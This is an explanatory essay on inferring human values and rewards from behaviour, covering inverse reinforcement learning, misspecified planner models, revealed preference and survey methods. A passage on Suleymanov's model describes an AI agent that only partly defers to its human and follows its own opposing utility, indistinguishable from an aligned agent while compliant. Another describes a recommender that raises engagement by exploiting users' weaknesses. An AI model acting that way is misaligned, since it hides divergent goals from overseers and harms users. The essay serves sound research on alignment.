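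Opposite goals can also fit the same behaviour when nobody is acting perversely. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player holds a full house and calls her opponent's bet. Only four tens could beat her, but the opponent has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. In this hand, the reward for one goal is exactly the negative of the reward for the other. Seeing how she plays when she knows his cards would help an observer identify her goal, but only if the observer assumes that she usually acts on what she knows.

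This ambiguity limits how low a helper can guarantee its regret will be, where regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy a helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. To see why, take the reward with the biggest gap G between its best and worst policies. Reversing this reward swaps the best and worst policies, so the helper's regrets under the two rewards add up to G, and one of them must be at least G/2.

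Suppose a waiter must bring a diner either soup or salad, and the diner values each somewhere between −1 and 1. The waiter's regret is the value the diner loses by not getting the better dish. If the waiter always brings soup, the regret could be 2, because the diner may value soup at −1 and salad at 1. If the waiter tosses a coin, the average regret is at most 1. Without an assumption about the planner, even a complete record of the diner's behaviour gives the waiter no better guarantee than the coin.

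### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but most people would choose the line. An observer might hope to use the same principle to reject the three artificial pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and write this length as K. A program that produces any pair that fits can also produce the policy, with one more short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A program that produces the policy can in turn produce any of the three artificial pairs with another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy". So, for some small number c,

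K(artificial pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c.

The artificial pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour. The reversed version of the correct pair is also about as simple as the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

The last step of the argument is that a reasonable pair, one that people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and mistakes, is probably much more complex. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy contains the bids but not how much of each bid was a mistake. A reasonable planner would have to specify that, and also why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

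Observers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would have to settle all such questions, which takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method that separates goals from errors.

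Even a small difference in complexity could matter. The usual way to favour simpler explanations is to halve an explanation's weight for each extra binary digit in its program. If a reasonable pair's program were 20 digits longer than an artificial pair's, the reasonable pair would start with about a millionth of the artificial pair's weight. Since both fit the behaviour perfectly, no further observation would change that ratio.

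### How strong the simplicity argument is

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stood for the correct pair and every other pair took millions of digits. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The limit is vague, but designing a special language does not help much, because the designer would already have to know which pair was correct and would be building the missing assumption into the language.

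A more serious weakness is that only part of the argument is proved. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable language, the artificial pairs are close to the simplest. They conjecture that reasonable pairs are much more complex, and support this with examples. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, complained that the submitted draft relied on a strong assumption about this without justifying it, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The same reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result about regret, and thought the argument about simplicity was the real contribution.

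The conjecture could be false. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest way to describe it might be to describe what people want and how they go wrong. In that case, a program for an artificial pair would have to contain the reasonable pair to produce the policy, so it would be slightly longer, and simplicity would favour the reasonable pair. The examples show that a reasonable pair is complex, but they don't show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour.

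The same argument does not apply to theories in physics. Physicists can reject a theory whose single law lists every event in history, because the list does not predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Each of the three artificial pairs, by contrast, predicts exactly what the diner would do in any situation, because the policy already covers every situation. Simplicity may help an observer find the policy, but an observer who knows the policy still has to divide it into goals and errors.

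The problem of reversed rewards does not depend on the conjecture. Engineers can write the same program to maximise a benefit or to minimise a penalty, and the two versions are about the same length. If a short program reproduces someone's behaviour by making a number as small as possible, we cannot tell from its length whether the number measures something the person wants to avoid or something they want but perversely reject.

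Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time does not exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner only has to follow the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three artificial pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

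### What people's agreement implies

People routinely judge one another's goals and errors, and often agree. If someone pushes on a door marked "pull", observers assume that the person wants to open it and has made a mistake, not that they enjoy pushing doors. Such judgements might seem to refute the argument that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw a different conclusion. Their result applies to human observers too, so people who agree about what someone values must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that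 this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes in food. Such assumptions seem so obvious that programmers may build them into a system without noticing.

The inference is sound if people agree on the basis of behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that their shared assumptions are true. We have some reason to trust those assumptions because people resemble one another and can use their own minds as a guide. For example, a person who has pushed the wrong way on a door knows what that mistake is like. But similar people can also share a mistake, and disagreements about which gambles are rational show that the agreement has limits.

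Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video recommender shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Each simulated user had five preferences, such as a taste for certain characters, and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. If D₁ is the mismatch between a video and the user's preferences, and D₂ is the mismatch between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses, the probability that the user watches to the end is

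exp(−D₁² − D₂²).

A system that knew both sets of features and tried to maximise completed videos got users to complete a video about 77 per cent of the time. A system that always chose the video that best matched the user's preferences did so about 46 per cent of the time. But compared with doing something else, users gained about 3 units of reward from the second system and lost about 2.4 from the first.

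The formula treats preferences and weaknesses the same way. If the researchers had swapped the two labels, every viewing record would have been the same, but the second system would have served users' weaknesses instead of their preferences. The researchers knew which features were preferences only because they had assigned the labels themselves. A company studying real viewers would have to assume which features were preferences or find out from something other than viewing records.

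### When the model is only slightly wrong

A designer who accepts that some assumption is necessary and chooses a plausible planner cannot count on a slightly wrong planner to give only a slightly wrong reward. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small mistake about the discount factor would cause only a small error in the reward, but two years later they found that this is not guaranteed.

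In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). They prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. At that distance, the inferred reward may have little to do with the true one.

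The original canteen, with soup on the left, shows how this can happen. Suppose the diner's true discount factor is 0.91 but the observer assumes 0.90. The diner still values soup at 2 and salad at 1. The observer infers a reward of 100 for turning left, −109.1 for eating soup and 1 for eating salad.

| Reward and discount factor | Left, then soup | Right, then salad | Advantage of soup |
|---|---|---|---|
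| Diner's reward at 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Observer's reward at 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Observer's reward at 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.91 | −0.19 |

Soup has the same advantage in the first two rows, so under the Luce rule the observer's reward predicts the diner's choices exactly. But a helper who learned the correct discount factor and kept the observer's reward would send the diner to the salad. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about what a person's actions lead to. By contrast, a wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies, as long as the true β is the same in every situation.

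This example needs two huge rewards that almost cancel out, so an observer who considered only modest rewards would avoid it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but the true reward must then be among those that remain. Their measure of distance also ignores how strong a preference is. Two nearly indifferent diners, one slightly preferring soup and the other salad, behave almost identically and would suffer little harm from being served the wrong dish, but their preferences count as complete opposites.

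Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give designers more hope. They too found a bad case, in which a model very close to the truth leads to a large error in the reward. But it required a person whose behaviour was unusual at exactly the points in the data. They also identified a condition that rules such cases out. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. When a strict version of this condition holds for both the person and the model,

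average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average error in the model's choice probabilities.

The number k measures how sharply the probabilities respond to changes in the reward. A better model then lowers the maximum possible error in the inferred reward. In simple simulated worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with both simulated and human players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

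The guarantee is weak for people who choose very consistently. With two options and the Luce rule, k cannot exceed P(soup) × P(salad) for any utility difference the observer considers possible. This product is 0.21 for a diner who takes soup 70 times in 100 but only 0.0099 for one who takes it 99 times, so the limit on the error is about 21 times higher for the second diner. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true, and do not establish how often their condition holds.

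These results suggest that a reasonable model will often give a reasonable reward. However, a designer who sees only behaviour cannot be sure they have avoided the bad cases, since the canteen observer's reward fitted every choice.

### Inefficiency is not indifference

People make a similar mistake about planners when they argue over what others really care about. Someone says they want a certain result but doesn't use a cheaper or more effective way to get it, so a critic concludes that they never wanted it. By this reasoning, employers who don't give intelligence tests don't want clever staff, and people who don't invest money for distant generations don't care about those generations.

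Inferring what people value from their choices assumes that they pursue their goals efficiently. An employer may want clever staff but fear a lawsuit or an awkward interview. Someone who cares about the distant future may never have heard of investing money for 200 years, or may doubt that it would still be there at the end. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly observe that people who fail to reach a goal within their power did not necessarily want to fail.

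How much the critic can conclude depends on the planner. Suppose that half of all people care about distant generations, and that people who don't care never set up a fund for them. If everyone who cares would set one up, a person without a fund certainly doesn't care. But if only 2 per cent of those who care would set one up, the chance that a person without a fund cares is 0.98/(0.98 + 1), or 49.5 per cent, barely below the original 50 per cent.

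Inaction is better evidence of indifference when the method is familiar, is known to work and takes little money or effort, and when the person has had many chances to use it. Even then, it may show only that the goal did not motivate the person to act. A smoker who keeps putting off quitting may care a great deal about living to see their grandchildren.

### Rational people who are unsure of their values

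Even if people made no errors, their choices would not settle what they value, because rational people can be unsure of their own values. Suppose Nadia and Omar each have some money to give away. Nadia thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only relieving suffering matters and a 40 per cent chance that only knowledge matters. Omar is sure that he values both, and gives relieving suffering 60 per cent of the weight and knowledge 40 per cent.

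| Recipient | Value for relieving suffering | Value for knowledge | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Observatory | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Medical research | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both give to medical research, and they would make the same choice from any other list of recipients. But suppose an adviser discovers a decisive argument that only relieving suffering matters. The adviser could then help Nadia by directing her money to the hospital, which would raise the money's value by her own standards from 7 to 10. Doing the same with Omar's money would lower its value to him from 7 to 6.

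Nadia and Omar would behave differently if they had a chance to learn the answer. Whichever answer is right, knowing it would let Nadia make a gift worth 10, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3 units of value to find out. Omar would give up nothing. An observer might therefore tell them apart by how they respond to philosophy books. They are hardest to tell apart when nobody knows the answer, because Nadia then has nothing to learn and her behaviour may never differ from Omar's.

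An adviser who already has the argument can tell it to both of them and see what they do. If Nadia switches to the hospital, the adviser still has to judge whether she has discovered what she already valued or the argument has changed her values.

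## What further evidence can narrow down

Observers can narrow the range of utilities that fit a person's behaviour by comparing choices made under different conditions, or by using evidence other than choices. For example, comparing someone's lunches with and without colleagues can show whether they choose a dish because they like it or because they fear being teased. Response times can help show whether a choice reflects a strong preference or careful choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that every such method needs an assumption that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

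### Rankings that no choice contradicts

The most cautious method accepts a ranking only if the person never chooses against it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, would rank soup above pie for a diner who never chooses pie when soup is available. They apply this rule to choice situations, each with a menu and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature that may affect the choice but an adviser would not count as part of what the person gets, such as which option is the default or how far ahead the person must order.

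| Menu | Ordered the day before | Ordered at the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad | Salad | Soup |
| Soup, pie | Soup | Soup |
| Salad, pie | Salad | Salad |
| Soup, salad, pie | Salad | Soup |

This diner never takes pie, so soup and salad both rank above it. But the diner chooses salad in advance and soup at the counter, so the rule doesn't rank one above the other. An adviser can rule out pie but has no guidance on which of the other two to serve.

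Rankings of this kind cannot form a cycle. If soup ranked above salad, salad above pie and pie above soup, the diner could not choose any of them from a menu of all three. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

The drawback is that observing more situations can only remove rankings. Suppose the canteen sometimes puts up a poster for its pies, and the diner always takes pie on those days if it is on the menu. The diner has now chosen pie over both other dishes, so no rankings are left. The original lunch record contains no rankings either, because the diner sometimes took soup and sometimes salad when both were available.

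Bernheim and Rangel accept that conflicts between choices could make them almost useless as a guide if an adviser counted every conceivable situation. They therefore let the adviser exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the chooser. If the poster gave a false price, excluding the poster days would restore both rankings. But the adviser would need to know that the price was false, and could not learn this from the diner's choices. Deciding between the advance orders and the orders at the counter is harder. Some people would ignore the orders at the counter because temptation may have affected them, and others would ignore the advance orders because people appreciate food properly only when it is in front of them.

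The rule also has to separate an option from the conditions of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if an adviser chose for the person. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. Being "chosen by the diner at the counter" is a condition of the choice, because it stops being true when the adviser chooses. This test limits how finely an observer can redescribe options to explain away a conflict. The diner's hunger still counts as part of the option, so the rule could rank soup above salad for hungry days only.

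### People who follow the default

To apply the rule, an observer has to see the same person in several situations, but often each person appears in only one. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what an observer can still learn about a group. In its example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Forty per cent of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent allow it when they have to opt out.

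Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and that making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it. The 40 per cent who opt in would then also have shared their data if sharing had been the default. Likewise, the 35 per cent who opt out would also have kept their data private if privacy had been the default. So 75 per cent of customers would make the same choice under either policy. If these consistent choices reflect what people want, 40/75 of this group, or 53 per cent, want to share.

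The other 25 per cent accept whatever the default is. Between 40 and 65 per cent of all customers want to share, depending on how many of this group do, so the company cannot tell what most of them want.

The range is wider if some customers distrust defaults. Suppose 10 per cent share their data only when sharing is not the default. The company would see the same 40 and 65 per cent if another 30 per cent always shared, 25 per cent never did and 35 per cent followed the default. The share who want their data used could then be anywhere from 30 to 75 per cent.

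Goldin and Reck suggest two ways to learn about the people who follow the default. A researcher can assume that they want the same things as consistent choosers who resemble them in traits such as age and income. Or the researcher can change how easily the default sways people, for example by putting some people under time pressure, and see how the preferences of the consistent group change. The second method works only if time pressure affects how people choose without affecting what they want.

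Goldin and Reck applied their methods to company pension plans. Among employees who would make the same choice under either default, a sizable majority preferred to enrol. However, employees' preferences were strongly related to how easily the default swayed them, so this group was not representative of all employees. After allowing for this, Goldin and Reck concluded that most employees probably wanted to enrol, though those likely to leave the company within two years were less likely to want to. Their methods would not detect a mistake that people make under both defaults, such as believing that the pension pays much more than it does.

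### Menus that separate two utilities

Varied menus can reveal more when two different utilities produce a single record. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI agent that chooses on someone's behalf. In what he calls the Luce Alignment Model, the agent sometimes follows the person's utility and otherwise follows its own:

P(x) = α × h(x)/H + (1 − α) × a(x)/A.

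Here h(x) is the exponential of option x's utility to the human, with β set to 1, and a(x) is the same for the agent. H and A are the sums of h(x) and a(x) over the menu. Suleymanov uses "compliance" for α, which is how often the agent defers to the human, and "alignment" for how similar the two utilities are.

In his first example, retold here with lunches, the human's numbers for soup, salad and stew are 3, 2 and 1. The agent's are 1, 2 and 3, and α is one half.

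| Menu | Human's own choices | Agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad, stew | 50%, 33%, 17% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Soup, salad | 60%, 40% | 47%, 53% |

The agent chooses soup and salad equally often from the full menu of three dishes, so it appears indifferent between them if we observe only that menu. When soup and salad are the only options, it slightly favours salad. A single Luce rule would not allow that change, so the change reveals a mixture of Luce rules.

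An observer who has also seen the human's choices can work out α. For any guess, the observer subtracts the human's part and rescales what remains:

agent's own choices = (observed choices − α × human's choices) / (1 − α).

If we guess that α is one half, the ratio of soup to salad in the remainder is 0.5 on both menus, as the Luce rule requires. If we guess one quarter, the ratio is 0.83 on one menu and 0.73 on the other, so that guess is wrong. Once α is known, the remainder gives the agent's own utility.

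Suleymanov proves that an observer who sees only the agent's choices can almost always recover both utilities from four or more options, provided the choices violate the Luce rule. In his second example, the equations for one option leave three candidate values, one of which is false. The observer can rule it out because it would require a different α to explain the other options. But the observer still cannot tell which utility is the human's, because an agent that defers to its human three-quarters of the time makes the same choices as one that defers a quarter of the time with the two utilities swapped.

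These proofs assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every choice. In the lunch example, the shift from 50 to 47 per cent soup is so small that an observer would need roughly 1,800 choices between soup and salad from each menu to distinguish it from chance. In the model, every departure from the Luce rule comes from the mixture, but an agent that sometimes overlooked a dish would depart from the rule too. And if the agent's choices match the human's exactly, nobody can tell whether the agent shares the human's utility or just defers to it. The difference could matter later, because a deferring agent with opposite goals would do much more harm if it became slightly less compliant.

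An observer who sees the human's choices learns only which utility reproduces them. If the human orders soup out of habit, the habit is counted as part of the human's utility, and a compliant agent will copy it.

A different use of menus can help an observer account for temptation. The owner of the smart pantry ate whatever Doritos were in the house but kept only small bags there. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves that if the observer ignores temptation, what such a person eats cannot reveal what they wanted before they were tempted. Choices between menus can reveal this, because someone who prefers a cupboard without Doritos to the same cupboard with them is trying to avoid eating them. The method assumes that people foresee their own temptations, since someone who expects to resist the Doritos has no reason to keep them out of the house.

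### Learning someone's errors from tasks with known goals

If an observer knows what a person is trying to do in some tasks, the observer can learn from the person's failures there how they make mistakes, and allow for the same mistakes where the goal is unknown. Suppose the diner chooses between pairs of cash vouchers, one worth $1 more than the other, and takes the better voucher 88 times in 100. The Luce rule gives a β of ln(88/12), or about 2 per dollar. If the diner chooses lunch with the same care, the 70 soups and 30 salads imply that soup is worth 0.85/2, or about 42 cents, more than salad.

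In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulations to train a neural network to imitate how a biased person plans, without specifying the bias, and then used the network to infer the rewards the person was pursuing. This sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. The researchers concluded that, for now, programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

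Later work showed that knowing roughly what kind of mistake a person makes can be enough. Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies choices with a right answer that the chooser may not know. For example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

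If every case is clear, all doctors make the same decisions and an observer learns nothing about c. Doubtful cases are more informative. A doctor who treats patients with a 20 per cent probability of a heart attack, but not those with a 10 per cent probability, has a c between 0.1 and 0.2. To this doctor, missing a heart attack is between four and nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

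Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover c if the doctor ignores some of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest. Under further conditions, the observer can do this without knowing which evidence the doctor ignores. The observer must still know how likely a heart attack is given what the doctor could see. A doctor who believes every risk is twice as high as it is will start treating at a true probability of 10 per cent instead of 20, and will appear to care more about missed heart attacks than they do.

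This kind of calibration assumes that people make errors at a similar rate in both tasks. Enke and Shubatt present evidence that people make more errors in complex choices, and comparing lunches may be much harder than comparing vouchers, so the voucher task may understate the diner's errors at lunch. Calibration also assumes that the observer knows the diner's goal in the voucher task. If the diner sometimes picks the smaller voucher because the larger one is for a shop they dislike, the observer will mistake a preference for carelessness.

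### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can report every reward that fits the evidence, rather than choose one, and see which decisions those rewards support. Suppose the observer of the lunch record does not know whether colleagues tease the diner for ordering salad. Soup is better by 0.85 if they don't tease the diner, and salad is better by 0.65 if they do.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to act on such a set. An optimist picks any reward in it and hopes that it is right. A pessimist minimises the largest possible loss, and so serves soup, which can leave the diner worse off by at most 0.65. The third approach averages over the rewards. If teasing and no teasing are equally likely, soup is better by 0.1 on average, but if the chance of teasing is 60 per cent, salad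 is better by 0.05. Lazzati and Metelli show that even seemingly neutral weights can be biased, because giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some patterns of behaviour more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They propose weights without this bias, though an observer who knows something about the canteen may have better ones.

More demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards, even if none of them chooses perfectly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. They keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. Suppose two waiters serve the same regular customer. Ana always brings soup, which is at most 0.1 units worse than the best dish, and Ben always brings salad, which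 is at most 0.2 units worse. The observer still doesn't know which dish is best, but can bring soup and lose at most 0.1 units.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and that with enough variety among demonstrators the remaining rewards can come close to those that justify the best behaviour. They also construct cases in which standard methods that return a single reward keep a fixed error, while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. However, their method relies on the stated limits being correct. If Ana's soup is actually 0.5 units worse than the best dish, the true reward is not in the set, and the mistake will not produce a contradiction, because a constant reward fits any limits.

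The chooser may also have known something that the record leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, an observer might conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The 30 salads could have a similar explanation if the diner ordered them on hot days and the record omits the weather.

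Benac and colleagues measure how much information would have to be missing for the choices to make sense. Their program first finds the single reward that best explains the record. It then adjusts that reward separately for each patient, as little as it can while bringing the recorded choices close to optimal. In a simulated navigation task with one hidden yes-or-no fact, the average adjustment was 1.2. It was about the same when that fact affected two decisions, and 2.7 when two separate facts affected them.

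They also applied the method to real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. The adjustment was 13.7 when they gave the program only the time of each decision, and 13.6 when they added measurements that did little to predict treatment. With all the recorded measurements, it fell to 5.6. The method therefore seems to respond to useful information and not just to the amount of data. The adjusted rewards also matched far more of the doctors' decisions, but that is weaker evidence, since separate adjustments for each patient were almost certain to improve the fit.

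The size of the adjustment measures missing information only if the doctors chose nearly optimally, as Benac and colleagues assume. If the doctors made more errors when they were tired, the program would attribute those errors to information missing from the record. An outside check, such as asking the doctors what they had noticed, could help distinguish errors from missing information.

### Asking people what they want

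Asking is most useful when behaviour is misleading in a consistent way. If teasing lowers the apparent value of salad by 1.5 units, even a very long lunch record will be wrong by 1.5. Suppose the diner's own ratings also exaggerate the appeal of salad, by 0.5 units, because salad sounds healthy, and that separate answers vary with a standard deviation of 2. Then

average squared error = 0.5² + 2²/(number of answers).

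A single answer has an average squared error of 4.25, compared with 1.5², or 2.25, for the record. Averaging two answers gives the same error as the record, and averaging four reduces it to 1.25. Stated preferences are therefore a better guide than behaviour when they are less biased and the observer can average enough answers.

In an experiment published in 2025, Smitha Milli and other researchers compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the latest posts from accounts that users followed. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose, and said its choices made them feel worse about their political opponents. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content. But it may also have shown people more posts from their own side, and users may have understated how much they enjoy conflict.

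What people say they value is also subject to bias. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, and some studies had much higher ratios. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge an option differently when they read a description of it than when they experience it.

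Asking people for reasons can even make them choose worse. In a 1993 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to think about why they liked or disliked each of several posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons tended to pick a different kind of poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it than the other students were with theirs. Perhaps they had favoured posters whose merits were easy to put into words. For something like a poster, a choice made without giving reasons may therefore predict later satisfaction better than an answer people have reasoned out.

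Companies can combine the two kinds of evidence. Milli describes a system, tested on millions of Twitter users, that treats one clear request, such as "don't show me this", as strong evidence of what a user values. The system uses that request to learn how to interpret likes, replies and other behaviour. This method needs few answers from each person, but a wrong assumption about what the request means would distort how the system interprets all the other behaviour.

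Researchers can use longer interviews to look for the reasons behind a preference. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot and discussed with GPT-4 what a good answer should take into account. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

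Participants answered questions from GPT-4 about what they pay attention to when they make similar choices, and GPT-4 turned their answers into a short description called a values card. As in Edelman's earlier work, a card should leave out anything that matters only as a means to an end. Participants then read stories that GPT-4 wrote about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues used the votes to build what they call a moral graph, which has 85 values and 100 links. Each link runs from one value to another that most voters considered wiser.

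The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants finished with a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". About 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly on the graph. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top as more people voted, although the process gave these women no extra weight.

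These results show that people with opposing politics can accept a common process, but they are weaker evidence that the process found what participants value. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Telling the same stories in reverse would test this. Participants were about as likely to approve of cards written for a different request (38.3 per cent) as of cards written for their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it would also happen if the cards were too general for anyone to reject.

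Klingefjord and colleagues also had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph, so they could not say whether people would be more satisfied with its answers. In the interviews, people said how a chatbot should advise a stranger. Someone may sincerely want it to encourage a girl to make up her own mind, but still want firm advice on their own decisions.

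## Whether there is an underlying utility to find

All these ways of gathering better evidence assume that choices can fail to show how much each option matters to a person. Some economists and philosophers argue that economics needs nothing beyond the choices themselves, because they regard preferences as patterns of choice. Others regard preferences as states of mind that produce choices. Many psychologists argue that people often have no preference until someone asks for one.

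### Preferences as patterns of choice

In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". They argued that a utility function only summarises choices, so evidence from brain scans or surveys of feelings cannot refute it.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a similar account of preference with an example from her own life. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available each day. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. An economist who lists only "coffee" and "tea" as options can fit these choices to a fixed ranking only if Thoma is indifferent between the two. She isn't, because she would have made the same choices even if her flatmate had mislaid the drink she wanted.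 The economist therefore needs more detailed options, such as "coffee on a day with an important meeting". To cover other mornings, the options may also have to specify how much milk is left and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to options as detailed as these. When she makes coffee half asleep, she thinks of it only as delicious coffee. She would have made tea before a meeting, but she has never compared "coffee when I have no meeting and am not late" with the corresponding cup of tea. The utility function still fits her choices, so she takes it to describe a pattern in them. The same kind of function can then describe the choices of a hurried shopper or a pigeon, provided those choices are consistent. The economist must still describe the options as the chooser sees them, as Thoma accepts elsewhere.

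Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, treats statements about preferences as shorthand for what someone would choose in various circumstances. He imagines Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware that he neither uses nor enjoys, although he would much rather rent films. A model that overstates Adam's preference for kitchenware may predict his monthly spending well. Clarke thinks an economist should accept the model when estimating how a tax will affect Adam's purchases, but reject it as a description of his mind.

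Unlike Gul and Pesendorfer, Clarke thinks that evidence other than choices can test such a model. Suppose people choose between bundles of x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi as if they were maximising

a ln x + (1 − a) ln y.

Someone whose *a* is 2/3 takes four Cokes and one Pepsi over two of each, while someone whose *a* is 1/4 takes two of each. Estimating *a* from choices takes a year for each person. But if the skin's electrical response to a sip of Coke predicts *a*, researchers can quickly test a thousand people. Physiological data can support or undermine the model, even though it describes only choices.

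If preferences are patterns of choice, much of the underdetermination in the lunch record disappears. A diner who prefers soup by 0.85 with a β of 1 and a diner who prefers salad by 0.85 with a β of −1 would choose alike on every menu, so the two descriptions would describe the same preferences. Uncertainty about unseen choices would remain. For example, the two utility functions that fitted Dana's purchases of bread and cheese would still predict different next baskets.

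However, the claim that choices track welfare disappears too. Gul and Pesendorfer count a change as an improvement for someone if that person would choose it. By this definition, another saucepan improves Adam's life whenever he would buy one. Because it is a definition, nobody can refute it, but it also gives us no grounds for thinking that Adam is better off. Clarke limits his defence to economics as a descriptive science and leaves policy aside.

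### Preferences as states of mind

Hausman thinks economists already treat preferences as mental, whatever they say about them. He calls preferences "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank options, subjective because the ranking depends on how the person understands the options, and total because they take in everything that influences the choice apart from the person's beliefs and constraints. If Jack orders one scoop of ice cream instead of two, his preference already reflects his diet, his large dinner and the risk to his suit. A total evaluation can still be hasty or ill-informed.

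One reason to prefer this account is that a pattern of choices cannot cause itself. If preferences are such patterns, "she chose the falafel because she prefers it" seems to mean that she chose it because she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that we can explain a choice without naming its cause, by showing how it fits with many others. Thoma adds that citing a mental preference often explains very little. A child who says she swapped one trading card for another "because I preferred it" has not told us whether the new card was prettier or completed a set. An observer can infer such reasons from a pattern of swaps without assuming that the child also has an overall preference in mind.

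Mentalists, who hold that preferences are states of mind, can reply that describing a pattern of choices leaves out whatever produces them. If an observer sees Thoma only on days without meetings, "always prefers coffee" sums up that record perfectly. But it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because the same mechanism would lead her to make tea before a meeting. Mentalists also do not have to say that she consciously compared detailed options. Functionalists, for example, identify a mental state by what it does, so her preference could be a mechanism she is mostly unaware of.

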